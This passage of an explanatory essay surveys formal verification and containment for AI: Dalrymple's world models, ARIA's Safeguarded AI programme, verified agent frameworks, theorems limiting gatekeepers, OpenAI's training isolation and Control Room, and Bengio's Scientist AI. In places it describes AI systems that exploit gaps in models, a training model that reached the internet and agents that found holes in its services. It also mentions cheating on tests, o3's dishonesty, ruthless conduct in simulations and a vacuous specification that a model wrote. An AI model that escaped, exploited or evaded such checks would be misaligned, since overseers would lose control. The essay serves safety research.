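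Dalrymple and his co-authors make a similar calculation for systems that run in steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a full proof of safety over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and each step lasts an hour, the formula gives 99.8% for a day but only 42% for a year. The true figure may be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause harm. Still, the calculation supports their suggestion to approve a system for a limited time and verify it again before it continues. The second check is much more useful if somebody has updated the model in the meantime, because the same proof will always pass against the same faulty model.

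Engineers can build some of their doubts into the model, for example by widening a range or requiring a plan to be safe under several rival theories. The 1% stands for whatever they haven't thought of. No proof can produce that number, so they have to estimate it, perhaps from how often similar models have failed.

An untrusted AI makes the estimate harder. A gap in the model might matter for only one schedule in a million, so a random schedule would almost certainly avoid it. But an AI that was trying to do damage and understood the grid better than the engineers could search for a schedule that passes the check and exploits the gap. Dalrymple's rule that an answer must be provably unique would remove most of the AI's choice of schedule, but it wouldn't close the gap in the model.

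Monitoring helps if the model's error shows up in the measurements early enough for the backup to act, but the proof that the backup is safe may rest on the same faulty model. In their self-driving car example, Dalrymple and his co-authors reduce this danger by giving the backup a smaller set of safety rules and a model with weaker assumptions.

### Why Dalrymple wants equations and not a simulator

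In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple said that people commonly misunderstand a world model as a simulator that shows what will happen next. A simulator produces one possible future each time it runs, so a series of runs that show no problems has the same limits as any other set of tests. If the simulator is a trained network, it may also make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations unlike its training data, and a new kind of plan may well lead to such a situation.

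Dalrymple wants a model that supports proofs. His example is a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, which doesn't require forecasting any particular hurricane. Physics can sometimes supply the limit directly, because the energy in a system restricts how likely a very large disturbance is. An AI can also divide a long argument into parts, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. One proof might show that a substation keeps its voltage steady as long as the lines feeding it stay within certain limits, and another would show that the lines stay within those limits.

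Neural networks can still do much of the computation. The equation for a flow of air or water may be short but very hard to solve. A network can propose a solution, and a checker can substitute it into the equation and measure the error.

This plan needs a written account of the relevant science. Dalrymple thinks people can produce one because good scientific theories tend to be short. Good engineering designs often aren't; a graphics chip, for example, has billions of components. He expects a superintelligent AI's plans, and the proofs that they are safe, to be too complicated for anyone to follow. But he thinks the scientific community as a whole could just about understand the assumptions behind the proofs. Many thousands of scientists, perhaps hundreds of thousands, would audit them with help from AI. The 2024 paper makes a similar point about chess, whose rules are much simpler than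 any program that plays it well.

Guaranteed safe AI therefore still depends on understanding, but Dalrymple wants people to understand the part of the world that the AI can affect, whereas MIRI wanted them to understand the AI itself. This is a reasonable requirement for a grid, which engineers built from parts they had already studied, but a much more demanding one in domains where nobody has found a short theory.

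### Viruses, people and missing data

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that physics, chemistry and biology are messy sciences without complete sets of symbolic rules, so a proof can cover only a simplified picture of the world. He compared the proposal with the engineering of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain failures in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if the computer short-circuited. According to one analysis he cited, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions.

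A gatekeeper for a DNA synthesis machine would have to model far more than a landing. Dickson thought the only way to predict precisely how a new virus affects people would be to simulate a whole body for years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a good enough simulator, researchers would not have the data to start it. It took Google years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

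Ammann replied that nobody needs to simulate a body to show that a virus is harmless. A virus has to enter a cell before it can infect anyone, so a checker could work out whether any protein the virus makes, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let it in. The check involves a patch of cell membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair would let the virus in, it cannot infect people. A rule requiring this would also forbid some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells too.

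This is a far smaller problem than Dickson's, but it is still unsolved, and Ammann says the wider defence she would build on it is too hard for current capabilities. It also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, avoids most of the biology by proposing a machine that would make only sequences approved by a safety board. Engineers would then need a proof about the machine, and the board would make the difficult judgements about biology.

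Ammann responds to the problem of missing data by arguing that exact predictions require exact starting conditions, but checking that a value stays within a limit often does not. An engineer who only wants to know that a power line will stay below its maximum temperature can start from a range of temperatures. This works well for power lines but less well for toxicity, because whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone, as the 2024 paper acknowledges in a footnote.

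Dalrymple and his co-authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both very accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would itself be an AI with general human abilities. They suggest listing what people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe whichever of these they do. This may be enough for a grid, because the total demand of a million households stays within fairly narrow limits. The approach is harder to apply to the operator in the control room. If the list includes sabotage, perhaps no plan will pass, but leaving it out means the guarantee does not cover it.

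Ammann recommends the approach for grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and small disturbances don't grow out of control, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. One commenter asked her how anyone could write a safety specification to stop an AI from exploiting human psychology. Another suggested strictly limiting how many bits the AI may send to people, but admitted that nobody yet knows what limit would be safe.

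Specifications are hard to write even without trying to model minds. Dickson asks how anyone would define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. Designers can choose something easier to measure instead, but a measure that matches harm in ordinary conditions may stop matching it once a capable AI searches for plans that score well. Ammann replies that designers often need only a list of states to avoid, such as an overheated line, rather than a complete account of what people value. She adds that other approaches to AI safety also have a gap between what people write and what they mean, and that here outsiders can at least read the specification and object. This openness is an advantage, but it helps only with mistakes that somebody notices.

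Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann would use cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie the proof to the machine. This is a sensible answer, but it requires the buyer to trust the hardware and its manufacturer too.

The 2024 paper gives a more general reply to people who think the world is too complicated to model. An AI can endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work, and such plans work only if the world is fairly predictable. Accurate world models should therefore be possible by the time anyone urgently needs them. This argument gives some reason to think that an accurate model can exist, but not that people could audit one, since the AI's own model may consist of billions of weights that nobody can read.

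Hatfield-Dodds thought the design moved the problem without solving it, because developers would still have to convince him that the world model was accurate. He would rather they listed the dangers directly and argued about each one. Dalrymple and his co-authors can fairly reply that any such argument also relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model requires people to write them down.

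Their critic made a stronger objection in a comment on Ammann's post. He complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when they argue that the method can work, but about powerful AI in general when they argue that it matters. He called the proposal "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. He also thought that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe" but unfair to the design, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't.

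Ammann answers the question of scope by arguing that narrow uses can add up. If people could secure power grids, water supplies and the software that runs them, a rogue AI would have fewer ways to do damage. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it changes the aim from making powerful AI safe to making the world harder to attack. The British programme later made the same change.

### A programme that depended on cooperation

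Dalrymple had published the first version of his plan, the Open Agency Architecture, in 2022. He expected it to take five to ten years, while Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, expected 30 to 60. Under the plan, researchers would develop a safe way to use very powerful AI, and governments would then make sure that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous used that method or an equivalent.

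The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, took up the plan as a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple. His 2024 programme thesis divided the work into three strands. The first was to build a language and software for world models, specifications and certificates. The second was to adapt leading AI models to help write the world models, search for proofs and train controllers that could pass the checks. The third was to use a controller in at least one real setting where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

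In the thesis, Dalrymple also set out why rivals might agree to use such systems. He treated the decision as a game in which each player chooses whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. He thought most people expected this to take about 30 years and earn only 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI, in which case nobody would want to cooperate. If it took less than 15 years and earned more than 5%, the game would become a stag hunt, where each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. He hoped a successful demonstration would persuade people that the better figures were realistic.

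In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that ordinary models would soon be able to do most of what the strand was supposed to develop. He had already told colleagues that he would probably reject every team applying for the strand's main phase, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop the strand. The programme would instead put more into the tools and extend them to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

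ARIA dropped the strand because AI was improving faster than planned, not because it had decided against proofs. The political half of the plan fared worse, and Dalrymple said in the podcast interview that he no longer thought an agreement to slow down was feasible. He cited a Reuters report from late 2025 about a large Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argued that whether or not the project succeeds, China's leaders have reason to believe it might, so they are less willing to hold back. He also thought that companies and governments had become less afraid of their own AI systems, because the systems seemed to be behaving better, and now saw a rival secretly breaking an agreement as the greater danger.

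He still believed the technical half could work, at least for narrow uses where people can reliably audit the specification. He thought engineers could build containers that a superintelligence could not escape for another 20 or 30 years. But his original schedule ran from 2027 to 2032, and he said the method would already have to be ready to serve as the main defence.

The technical and political problems are separate. A company could run its AI without a world model even if a perfect one existed, and the possible omission in the grid model would be just as dangerous if every government cooperated. But the claim that cooperation has become irrational is a forecast about governments, and it could turn out to be wrong. Dalrymple himself said that a serious warning incident might change governments' minds, and that the United States and China could still agree to keep the most dangerous capabilities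 away from the public.

### Trusting the character of an AI

By early 2026 Dalrymple had also changed his view of the AI systems themselves. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue from his time at ARIA, he expressed growing hope that some of them were already aligned enough to improve further through their own reflection. In April he started his own alignment initiative, according to Your Undivided Attention's *Have We Trained AI to Lie to Itself and to Us*. His estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe had fallen from more than 70% in 2022 to below 5%.

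Dalrymple still expects rogue AIs, but he also expects many aligned ones. He thinks the aligned AIs will be better at working together because their goals are similar, whereas rogue AIs will differ from one another. In this plan, formal verification would be used to help trustworthy AIs prove things to each other, so that they could form a coalition against the rest, rather than to confine an AI that nobody trusts.

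One of Dalrymple's reasons comes from research on emergent misalignment, which found that a language model trained to write insecure code may also start to praise Hitler. He concludes that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training in one virtue should strengthen the others. He thinks that training on human writing already leaves a model slightly on the good side. Rewarding a model for passing tests can push it toward the bad side, because cheating sometimes passes them, and he blames this for the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3. He argues that companies have a commercial reason to correct this, because people won't buy a misaligned product. He also believes that some moral claims are truer than others and that a wise enough mind can perceive which.

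The finding about insecure code shows that bad behaviour can spread from one kind of task to others, but not that good behaviour spreads as reliably or would last in a system much more capable than the people training it. The market argument works only for misbehaviour that customers notice. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, also pointed out that Claude, which many users consider the most aligned model, had been ruthless in business simulations run by the company Andon Labs. Dalrymple suspected that Anthropic had accidentally taught Claude to treat tests as games in which the usual rules don't apply, but he said he couldn't prove it.

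Dalrymple says that if 20 mostly reliable AIs work together, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against the group on a given day, a majority will never do so. If failures are independent, the chance of 11 or more on the same day is less than one in 10²⁷. But as with Drexler's panel of critics, copies of one model may fail together, and the chance could then be as high as one in a thousand. Dalrymple thinks that giving the copies different standing instructions probably makes them different enough, and that using different models is better still.

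His own conversations with the models persuaded him most. Since GPT-2 he had questioned new models to see whether they were becoming wise. He thought they were not becoming wise until 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 seemed to be heading in the right direction. He considered two later versions of Opus a step back and Claude Fable 5 a recovery. He described this evidence as "so empirical as opposed to rigorous that I can't even transfer the evidence", and said that listeners would be wrong to let his conviction change their minds.

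He is right about that, and it is a striking position for someone who had worked on certificates, which any stranger can check. Conversations are also evidence about behaviour, so the AI's reasoning remains a black box. As Claude Fable 5 wrote in an introduction to the episode, a model that had grasped something true about goodness would give wise answers, but so would one that had only learned to reflect what wise-sounding people approve of. Dalrymple allows for this too, assigning about one percentage point of his remaining 5% to the chance that he is wrong about AI becoming wise.

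### The programme without its political premise

Ammann took over the Safeguarded AI programme and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. In it, she confirmed that £18 million once set aside for the machine-learning strand had moved to tooling. She wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely", and that the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The tools are meant to cover more kinds of system than before, but the first applications are narrower, with cybersecurity ahead of power grids and medical devices.

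The new tools are mainly for AI agents. Ammann describes a database that lets many agents work on the same enormous proof at once and stores a theorem only after checking its proof. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because everything else depends on them. This fits Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proofs than with modelling. For now, the world-modelling work is mostly theory. In the podcast interview, Dalrymple said there was nothing to try yet, and he expected useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

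The programme still has to consider how far AI can be trusted. Ammann wants agents that can speed up the work without anyone having to trust them blindly, but she says how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Her open questions include whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. If a hostile agent persuaded people to accept a misleading assumption, even a sound checker could not reject it.

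Software is a sensible place to start because people wrote the rules it follows, so much less can be missing from a model of it than from a model of a virus or a crowd. HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, also offers a precedent. Its teams used formally verified components, including seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, in real machines such as a crewed helicopter. The components withstood long attempts by experts to break in. Such proofs have needed so much skilled labour that they were hard to extend to larger systems, and Ammann is betting that AI can now supply that labour.

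## A verified software boundary around an AI agent

A language model only produces text, so deleting a file or sending a payment requires an ordinary program, called an agentic framework, to read the text and carry out the request. Because people wrote the framework, they can prove properties of it that they cannot prove of the model. Moon and Varshney (2026) proved in *Containment Verification* that a small framework obeys a fixed policy whatever the model requests. They compare this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control fails. The proof needs no world model to predict harm because the policy covers only the framework's actions, not their consequences.

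### An agent that may write to one folder

Suppose a company wants an agent to write reports and save them only in a folder called /reports. The agent's framework accepts two kinds of action from the model: Write, with a path and some text, and Stop. Together they make up the action type, the complete set of values that the framework can receive from the model. When the framework receives a Write action, it checks whether the path is inside /reports. If it is, the framework saves the file. If not, it does nothing and waits for the next action.

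Moon and Varshney can prove that the framework never saves a file anywhere else without predicting what the model will do. They replace the model with a procedure that contains no code. The only information their verification tool, Dafny, then has about the returned value is its type, so it has to show that the policy holds for every possible value. Computer scientists call this havoc semantics.

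There are infinitely many possible actions, because the text can be any length, but the proof needs only three cases. A Stop action saves nothing, a Write action with a path inside the folder saves a file there, and a Write action with any other path saves nothing. No single action can break the rule, whatever came before it, so no sequence of actions can either. The proof holds whether the actions come from a careless model, a deceptive one or a random number generator.

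MIRI's agent could not approve its successor in this way, because nobody can list everything a system acting freely in the world might do. The framework's designers can list the kinds of action because they chose them.

### What the theorem assumes

Real frameworks are more complicated, so Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of the software. An abstract model sets out briefly what the framework should do, and an operational model describes in detail how it works. The policy is a condition on each step:

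*Π(s, a, e, s′)*

Here, s is the state of the software before the step, a is the action from the AI, e is the effect the framework produces outside itself, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the framework refuses an action, e is "no effect".

The theorem has two assumptions:

1. Every step of the abstract model obeys the policy, for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The operational model refines the abstract one. The two start in matching states. Whenever the operational model responds to an action, the abstract model can respond to the same action with a matching effect and end in a matching state. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the operational step.

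Every step of the operational model therefore obeys the policy, however the AI chooses its actions. In any run of the operational model, the starting state has a match in the abstract model, so the first step has one too. That step ends in matching states, so the second step also has a match, and so on. The matching steps form a complete run of the abstract model with the same actions. Every step in that run obeys the policy by the first assumption, so every step of the original run does too, by the last part of the second assumption.

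Dafny can check both assumptions for a particular framework, but it cannot check a further assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. This is the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the framework and appears in the model. If the agent could open a network connection directly, the theorem would still be true of the framework but would not cover that connection.

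The guarantee also depends on how narrow the action type is. If one action lets the agent run any command on the computer, a policy that permits that action permits whatever the command does. Designers who want a strong guarantee therefore have to decide in advance which few things the agent needs to do.

### PocketFlow and a rule that checked nothing

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which developers describe an agent's work as a network of steps. They verified the loop that moves the agent from one step to the next. The loop accepts four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent may read files only in its workspace, use only tools on an approved list and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny translated the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney tested the Python code with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions,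 it recorded only the permitted ones.

Versions of Claude wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that can see a program may write a specification that only describes what the program does, which the program would automatically pass. To prevent this, the model that wrote the safety property saw the framework's interface and a template of typical rules, but not the code behind them.

Each specification also had to pass three tests before the final verification. Dafny had to accept it as well formed. The proof had to fail when the system removed its main content, and also when a model inserted a plausible mistake.

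Moon and Varshney tried this on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering. They ran each agent with and without the restriction on seeing the code. All four runs passed the three tests, and Dafny verified every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the program.

Yet one of the verified specifications left out the rule that the document agent could read only approved documents. The template had fields for tools but none for documents. The model that could not see the code used the tool fields to stand for documents, so its rule still restricted what the agent read. The model that could see the code detected the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule "every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because the list contained no calls, and no rule restricted which documents the agent read. Moon and Varshney recommend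 also testing that each rule applies to something that can happen.

These results show that the method works for a very small framework. It is still an open engineering question whether it works for one with dozens of kinds of action. Moon and Varshney suggest applying it next to LangChain, a widely used framework.

### What the proof leaves out

In the example of the reports folder, the proof would rule out only the first of these events:

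| Event | Ruled out? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to write to /payroll | Yes | The framework refuses, however often the agent tries |
| The company put the wrong folder in the policy | No | The proof takes the policy as given |
| A fault in the operating system or hardware puts a file elsewhere | No | The model does not describe those layers |
| Another program gives the agent network access | No | This effect does not pass through the framework |
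| The agent saves a false or manipulative report in /reports | No | The policy permits any text there |

A policy can contain errors that are easy to miss. PocketFlow's policy requires every path to start with the workspace path. If a designer entered "/reports" and the software only compared characters, the rule would also accept "/reports-old/salaries.txt".

People also have to trust Dafny, its compiler, the definitions that match the two models and the small piece of code that passes actions to the framework. For the layers underneath, Moon and Varshney recommend sandboxes, which restrict what a running program can reach. Engineers audit and test sandboxes but normally do not prove them correct. In April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of Linux that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. A formally verified core such as seL4 would reduce this risk, but its proof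 also depends on the hardware working correctly.

A false report is a different kind of problem, because the framework is working as the company intended. It could block a payment the agent requests, but not a report that persuades a manager to make the payment. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method and expect designers to use other safeguards for them. These exclusions cover much of what people would worry about in an agent that mainly gives advice.

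They also argue that the guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a connection the designers forgot to model, so effect exclusivity may need better evidence.

### Checking each step and keeping a fallback

Refusing to save a file is usually safe, but refusing a command to equipment such as a battery requires a fallback, as in Dalrymple's grid example. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a trusted fallback available at every step.

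An untrusted planner, such as a language model, drafts several steps at once, for example four decisions about charging a battery. A trusted verifier simulates the draft and cuts it off before the first step that would break a constraint. Another test shortens drafts that are safe but too expensive. The controller carries out the longest part of the draft that passes both tests. If no part passes, a conventional solver supplies a single step, which the verifier also checks before the controller uses it.

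The cost test compares the draft with what the solver would probably have spent:

*cost of the draft + estimated cost afterwards ≤ estimated cost from now + tolerance*

Suppose the solver would spend an estimated £100 over the rest of the day, and the tolerance is £2. A draft passes if it costs £30 and leaves an estimated £71 to spend, because the total of £101 is within the £102 limit. It would fail if it left £75, because the total would be £105.

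A neural network can produce the estimates, because an error in them can waste money but cannot let an unsafe action through. The safety check has to be exact because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an approximate check may accept an action that slightly exceeds the limit.

In their safety result, the controller carries out only steps that the verifier has accepted, so every step is safe, no matter who drafted it. This requires an accurate verifier. The solver must also be able to find an acceptable step in every situation the system can reach, so the battery must never enter a state from which every choice breaks a constraint.

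In the experiments, a language model with 12 billion parameters broke the constraints in 98% of runs when it controlled a battery directly. With the verifier and solver in place, it broke none. The researchers also built an adversary that knew the whole design and tried to cause violations. The controller rejected all its drafts and used the solver at every step, so the system stayed safe but lost the time saving. On a larger task, deciding which power stations to run, drafts from a smaller language model made the system 2.96 times as fast as using the solver at every step, and costs rose by 2.1%. The experiments were simulations, so they did not test whether the verifier's description of a real battery or power station is accurate.

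This design gives a stronger result than Moon and Varshney's because the system always has a safe next step, rather than only refusing an unsafe one. But designers can use it only if they already have a safe way to do the whole job. The AI makes that job faster but cannot take on a job that the solver can't do.

### Why no rulebook can approve every safe program

Like any sound checker, both designs might refuse something safe. The framework in the folder example avoids this because it can always tell whether a path is inside /reports. Avoiding it is harder for a gatekeeper that has to read a program and decide, before the program runs, whether it will ever do something forbidden.

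*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the example of a rule that a program must never open a safe. It proves that no finite rulebook can approve every program that obeys this rule without also approving some that break it. The theorem assumes that the programs can express any computation and may run for an unlimited time. It also assumes that the rule concerns what a program visibly does, not how its code is written, and that every approval must come with finite evidence that a machine can check.

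One of Pérez-Acle's programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when he wrote in November 2026. If the program is unsafe, running it for long enough will show this, because it will eventually open the safe. But a million steps without incident do not prove that it is safe, and proving it safe would mean proving the conjecture. To approve every safe program of this kind, a rulebook would have to correctly identify every search that never ends, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows is impossible.

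Adding more rules does not help. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, somebody can write a program that searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. If the rulebook approved this program, the program would open the safe, and the approval would be wrong. The rulebook therefore never approves it, the search never succeeds, and the program never opens the safe. The program refers to itself, much like the sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence, so a longer rulebook still leaves out a safe program, though a different one.

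With a time limit, a gatekeeper can always find the answer by running the program in isolation for the whole period. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. Someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so if the verdict arrives before time runs out, it is wrong.

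A useful gatekeeper does not have to approve every safe program, however. Let P be all the safe programs, O the ones that people need the gatekeeper to admit, and A the ones it does admit. The requirement is:

*O ⊆ A ⊆ P*

The gatekeeper must admit every program people need and no unsafe ones, but it may reject safe programs outside O. If people need only programs that load a number and return it, for example, the gatekeeper can recognise them by their form. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet the requirement exactly when some set between O and P has a membership test that always finishes with the right answer. Linux already uses a gatekeeper of this kind, called eBPF, for small programs that run inside the operating system's core. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

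Difficult programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle found that 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running each for 128 steps or more missed none. But a hostile AI would not choose its programs at random.

### Guards for text and monitors for actions

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a similar result for guards that check a language model's output before anyone sees it. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and exact if it also passes every permitted one. Assuming the model can produce any finite string of characters, they show that an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always work out whether an output is forbidden.

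If the policy is not decidable, every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted outputs. A guard that blocked only finitely many could be corrected with a list of exceptions, which would make it an algorithm that decides the policy, and no such algorithm exists. An exact guard can enforce a ban on certain phrases, because that policy is decidable, but it cannot enforce a ban on all and only the false statements of arithmetic, because that policy is undecidable.

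A guard that blocks infinitely many permitted outputs may still block them rarely. For any given pattern of use, some finite collection of outputs accounts for more than 99% of what the model produces. A guard that passed only the permitted outputs in that collection would be sound and would block a permitted output less than 1% of the time. Someone would still have to find out which outputs in the collection are permitted, and no general method does that for every policy. Real models also limit the length of their outputs, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, and the theorem does not rule out an exact guard. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust a general promise of perfect filtering, but it is not evidence that filters fail in practice.

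Amer and colleagues also identify a case in which exact enforcement is possible with no limit on length. If designers can name the forbidden actions, and a monitor checks every action just before it happens and can stop it, the monitor can block exactly those actions without predicting what a program will do later. The framework in the folder example works this way, so the impossibility theorems do not contradict Moon and Varshney's guarantee. The requirement that the monitor check every action is effect exclusivity.

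The advantage disappears when the harm is in the text. A monitor can detect that the agent is about to deliver a report, but to block only harmful reports it has to assess their contents. Amer and colleagues prove that this is impossible to do exactly for an idealised reader who has unlimited time and memory and carries out any program written in the message. They note that this is not a theorem about persuasion. For human readers, the more immediate obstacle is that nobody has an exact definition to enforce, a problem Dickson raised about misinformation.

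They also warn that blocking more is not always safer, because a blocked message may contain a warning or a remedy. For example, an agent that can write only to /reports cannot send a warning anywhere else.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) makes a broader claim, based on the length of the shortest program that produces a string, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Hasan proves that, above some level of complexity, a fixed formal system cannot prove that a case both complies with a policy and has that much complexity. He concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level. This does not follow for a simple policy. If an agent saves a million random characters in /reports, a checker can confirm that the folder is correct by reading the path. It may be unable to prove that the characters have no shorter description,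 but the policy does not require that.

### Training without live internet access

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a much larger boundary, which the company tests but has not proved correct. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Agents can still practise browsing on saved web pages, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world". According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, OpenAI now requires the limits to hold even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to breach them. This requirement is close to what havoc semantics assumes about an AI, but OpenAI treats it as an engineering target.

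The hard part has been ensuring that no other connection exists. On September 20 a model in training gained limited internet access because of a configuration error. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. After the Hugging Face incident in July, the company had kept some connections to services for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI's finding that agents testing the system discovered vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened network restrictions. A proof about the tools the agents were meant to use would not have covered any of these connections.

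OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet or escape their limits. When these attempts fail, they still provide only a test record.

The company can also stop a model while it is working. OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces a central system that can halt a research job's output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job may continue before producing more output. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check there because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, while all requests to a model pass through a few standard pieces of software. Moon and Varshney chose to verify the framework for a similar reason. Control Room is not an exact monitor, because earlier permissions are stored temporarily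 and a model may go on producing output for up to 35 seconds after the decision to stop it.

OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during training because it cannot yet rely fully on the model's alignment. It also says the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. Once a model is ready for internal use, employees can give it access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal systems. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, monitoring and other safeguards. A policy can still specify which Slack channels an agent may post in, but not what its colleagues will do after reading the messages.

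## A learned predictor as the gatekeeper

To judge an agent's message, a gatekeeper has to predict what colleagues will do after reading it, and nobody has an audited world model of human behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposes training a neural network called Scientist AI to make such predictions. It would estimate the probability that another system's action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. A company that used Scientist AI would have to trust the predictor, which is also a trained network, instead of its agent.

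### A scientist that advises but does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI needs three things to be a dangerous agent: intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but it could act only by outputting probabilities, and its training would give it no goals.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the observations so far. An inference machine combines these theories to answer questions such as "How likely is this action to injure someone?" It keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next.

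Suppose an agent manages a hospital's stock of medicines and proposes to cancel an order. The rule "do not endanger patients" might cover only the patients now in the hospital, or also those who will arrive next week. The predictor estimates the chance that cancelling the order would violate at least one plausible reading of the rule. If the estimate is above a limit that people have set, the software blocks the cancellation. This design is much easier to apply than Dalrymple's plan for the power grid because nobody has to define harm formally, but it requires people to trust the predictor's understanding of ordinary words.

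The predictor must also be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent could find plans whose dangers the predictor misses. A learned gatekeeper for a superintelligent agent would therefore have to be superintelligent too, unlike a program that checks whether a list is sorted, which can be far simpler than the program that sorted it.

### The most cautious plausible theory

The same evidence often fits several theories, and they may disagree about whether an action is safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this situation to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A vote fails if the correct member is in the minority. The committee could always defer to its most worried member, but if some members have far-fetched theories, it will forbid almost everything. The paper proposes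 deferring to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

Bayes' rule measures how plausible a theory is. Each theory T starts with a prior probability P(T), and the data D change it to a posterior probability:

*P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all theories)*

Suppose that an agent wants to save electricity by switching off one of a factory's cooling pumps. Three theories about the remaining pumps could explain last month's temperature readings:

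| Theory about the other pumps | Prior | Probability of the readings | Posterior | Chance of overheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are sound | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1% |
| They are slightly worn | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2% |
| They share a failing part | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 30% |

The prior times the probability is 0.30 for the first theory and 0.15 and 0.05 for the other two. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.50, gives the posteriors.

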